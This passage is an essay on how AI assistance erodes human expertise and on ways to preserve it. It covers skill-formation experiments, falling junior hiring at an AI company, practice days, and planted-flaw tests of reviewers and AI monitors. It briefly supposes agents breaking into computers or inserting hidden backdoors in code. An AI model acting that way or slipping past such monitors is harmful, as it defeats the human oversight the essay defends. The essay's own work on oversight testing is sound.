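Nearly all of these doctors had learned to find polyps before they used AI. Someone who starts with AI may never learn how, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls never-skilling. Deskilling, by contrast, is the loss of a skill someone already had. The paper also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as good practice. Mis-skilling would be a particular problem for safety research, because reviewers who had learned the field from AI-written papers might share the errors they were supposed to catch.

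Experiments on learning give mixed results. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. PPC Land reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and that the AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so general experience didn't protect them when the material was new.

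Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. This is Bainbridge's argument on a small scale, since resolving the errors gave them practice.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who handed over the whole job took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent, while those who had the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. But the AI users fell into six groups, averaging about four people each, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have been better at learning anyway. Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded.

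*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite overall effect. 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Those who mostly asked it to explain things kept their advantage. Those who had it write the essay submitted better essays, but when they wrote another one unaided a week later, they did no better than students who had not been allowed to use AI the first time.

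The two trials also differed in what people were learning. The students were studying a topic, which an AI can teach by explaining it well, while the developers were learning a skill that the AI could perform for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports results similar to those of the developers' trial. In its first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI help at first. Once the AI was gone, those who had used it did worse and gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares many such experiments, reports that in trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was mainly to people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

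Part of the loss may come from spending less time on the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote short programs, and on one task those without AI took nearly twice as long. Two days later, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall any of their own code, compared with 4 percent of the others. If the AI group had spent the time it saved on a second program, the gap might have been smaller.

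*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found that programming students did significantly better only when they could still use AI during the test. That improvement is fine for somebody who will always have AI, but anyone planning for what to do without AI can't count on it.

### Where the next experts will come from

People usually learn to judge code or research by doing simpler work in a junior job, under somebody more experienced. Agents are best at this same simpler work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect at Anthropic, where the junior share of new technical staff has fallen from 27 to 9 percent since early 2025, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21 to 14 percent.

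Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled in size over this period. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, it now employs about twice as many juniors as before. The figures therefore show that the company has grown mostly by adding experienced people, not that it has dismissed its juniors.

The evidence that AI caused the change is observational but fairly direct. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the study. Junior staff numbers also grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. But Anthropic sells AI and so has reasons to show how much it can do, and outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report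 on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic is also too unusual to represent the software industry.

A rough calculation shows how many juniors a field needs. Suppose it has 100 experts, each of whom trained for five years and then works for 25. Four retire every year, so four trainees have to finish every year, and there must be 20 in training at any time even if none drops out. Juniors would then make up 17 percent of the total. Anthropic's 14 percent isn't far below that, but it will keep falling if juniors make up only 9 percent of new staff.

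Anthropic can hire experts whom other companies have trained, but only while those companies keep training them. Each company pays to train its own juniors and may lose them to a rival as soon as they become useful, so every company has a reason to leave the training to others. AI makes this worse by making juniors less useful while they are being trained.

Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to do the work. That makes sense for a company whose agents write most of its code, but nobody has shown that people can acquire good technical judgement without doing much technical work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers wrote better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps people need some expertise before they can learn from watching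 an AI work.

Staff at AI companies have noticed the risk to their own skills. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53, and found "both hope and concern". *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) lists losing skills as well as jobs among the concerns, and one person spoke of "coming to work to put myself out of a job". Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's report that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". OpenAI has warned that if AI develops its own successors without enough care, people may be unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

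By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees who directed them. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people build tools to keep track of the agents instead. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees this as an example of an old lesson from safety science, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't examine whether the long periods agents spend waiting matter to the business. If they don't matter much, people could let the agents wait and use some of their time to keep up their own skills.

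### What it costs to keep them

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to have operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. A software team could work without AI one day a month. If AI makes its programmers four times as productive, they get a quarter of their usual work done that day, which lowers their output for a month of 20 working days by 3.75 percent. The loss can't exceed 5 percent however good the AI gets, because the team goes without it on only one day in 20.

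Nobody has tested how much unaided practice programmers need, so one day a month is a guess. What they practise probably matters more than how long they spend on it. A team could plant a fault in a part of its system that agents wrote and time how long people take to find and repair it. This would let the team estimate k, the extra effort of doing the work themselves, before they have to do it. Skilled people may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless a manager was there.

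Bainbridge recommended simulators for situations that are too rare or dangerous to practise for real. A crude simulator can teach how a plant basically behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach people how to approach an unfamiliar problem. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. An AI company that rehearses shutting down a misbehaving agent should therefore vary the exercise and sometimes leave out the alarm.

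In their daily work, teams can also take time to understand the AI's code after it is written. In the developers' trial, this took 4.5 minutes longer than handing everything over to the AI, about 23 percent more time. That is a much larger share of working time than a day a month, so it makes sense mainly for junior staff and for the parts of a system that people will have to repair themselves.

Recording the reasons behind a design takes less work than maintaining human skill, and the records help people as well as agents. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that shows developers the design decisions in agent-written code so that they can discuss them. In a study, 14 developers each spent 25 minutes with the tool and 25 minutes with Claude Code, which is too short to show whether the records would help someone who opened the code a year later. Records also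 don't replace skill, because somebody still has to be able to judge whether a recorded decision was good.

Keeping junior jobs to train people costs the most, since a company pays salaries for work that agents could do more cheaply. It would get more for its money if it chose the work for what it teaches. Juniors who repair broken code and explain the fault to a senior colleague get practice they would otherwise lose to AI, but they may learn little from a year of approving agents' changes. Governments or groups of companies could share the cost, which would reduce the incentive to leave training to others.

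Companies can also reserve some decisions for people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that people decide whether to approve large training runs, release a model or weaken oversight of agents. The main drawback is delay, which is small for rare decisions. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions as agents take on more research, but hasn't said which ones. Such a rule doesn't guarantee that people use their own judgement, as Anthropic's trial with the analysts showed. Asking the person in charge to write down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation would take very little effort and might help.

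### Planting flaws to test reviewers

A company can plant mistakes to find out whether people still notice them. American airports project images of weapons onto security officers' X-ray screens and record how often the officers spot them. Clinical laboratories have to test samples whose correct results are known only to the examiners, and they face sanctions if they do badly. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same kind of test for AI companies. Testers would hide flaws, such as a code change that opens a secret way into a system, among the AI agents' ordinary work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the people.

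Apollo Research has tested some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors this way, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

Such a test need not take much of the reviewers' time. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so adding five a week with planted flaws would give them 10 percent more to read. If they caught 45 of the 60 planted flaws they saw over 12 weeks, the company could estimate that they catch about 75 percent of flaws like these, give or take 11 points. A large decline would show within a few months, but a small one would take much longer to detect.

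Companies could test the other abilities similarly. They could give researchers an AI-written paper with a planted mistake and see whether they find it, or give executives a flawed proposal from an agent and see whether they reject it. People who make good decisions about real proposals might still miss a planted flaw, but if a company's executives approved nearly all the flawed proposals, it would have little reason to trust its approval process.

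These tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people who suspect a test pay more attention. They also cover only flaws that somebody has thought of, and the most dangerous mistakes in alignment research may be ones nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if somebody makes it fail on purpose. Testers should therefore plant flaws in the material under review without tampering with the agents, and tell reviewers afterwards which flaws were planted. The tests also give reviewers regular practice at finding errors, which Bainbridge's operators lacked.

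### Which skills can lapse

Many skills disappear without anyone missing them. Accountants no longer do long sums by hand because software does them, which leaves more time to think about tax. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering the details of a language to matter less as AI improves. They tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind it, the skills they thought people would need to supervise AI. Some loss of skill can be worth accepting for a better result. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Results from later studies of everyday practice cast doubt on that benefit, but if it is real, patients at a clinic where the AI nearly always works may be better off even if their doctors become less skilled at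 working without it.

People need to keep a skill unless they would notice the AI failing even without it, and could relearn it or find someone who has it before the failure did serious harm.

| Skill | Would people notice the failure? | Could they recover the skill in time? | Can it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a programming language's exact rules | Yes, the program won't run | Yes, from a manual | Yes |
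| Translating an old program into another language | Yes, if they can compare it with the original | Usually, since the old program still runs | Yes |
| Repairing the company's payment system | Yes, customers can't pay | No, sales stop at once | No |
| Stopping an agent that is breaking into computers | Only if a monitor or a person catches it | No, there may be only minutes | No |
| Judging whether an honesty test measures honesty | Perhaps not | No, it may take years | No |

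Which skills people need to keep depends on the organisation. A hospital can't spend a month learning to repair a failed system, as a hobbyist could with a website. Not everyone in an organisation has to keep every skill. A company may need only a few people who can repair its payment system without AI, as long as they don't all leave at once. It can have those people practise without AI and let the rest use it all the time.

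The hardest objection is that people may be unable to keep up, however much they practise. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years of full-time work to read the text the agents produced in 88 hours. Nobody had to read it, because a computer could check the finished proof. People still had to check that the proof answered the right question, but that takes far less time than following how the agents found it.

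Most of alignment has no such check. People who keep practising can still recognise a badly designed experiment or ask what ten papers have in common, and these skills should be useful while AI's research is only somewhat better than theirs. If the research moves beyond what they can follow, more practice won't be enough. Bainbridge described a similar problem with plants that fail within seconds, too quickly for any operator to respond. Engineers then need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that they shouldn't build the plant if they can't build such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.
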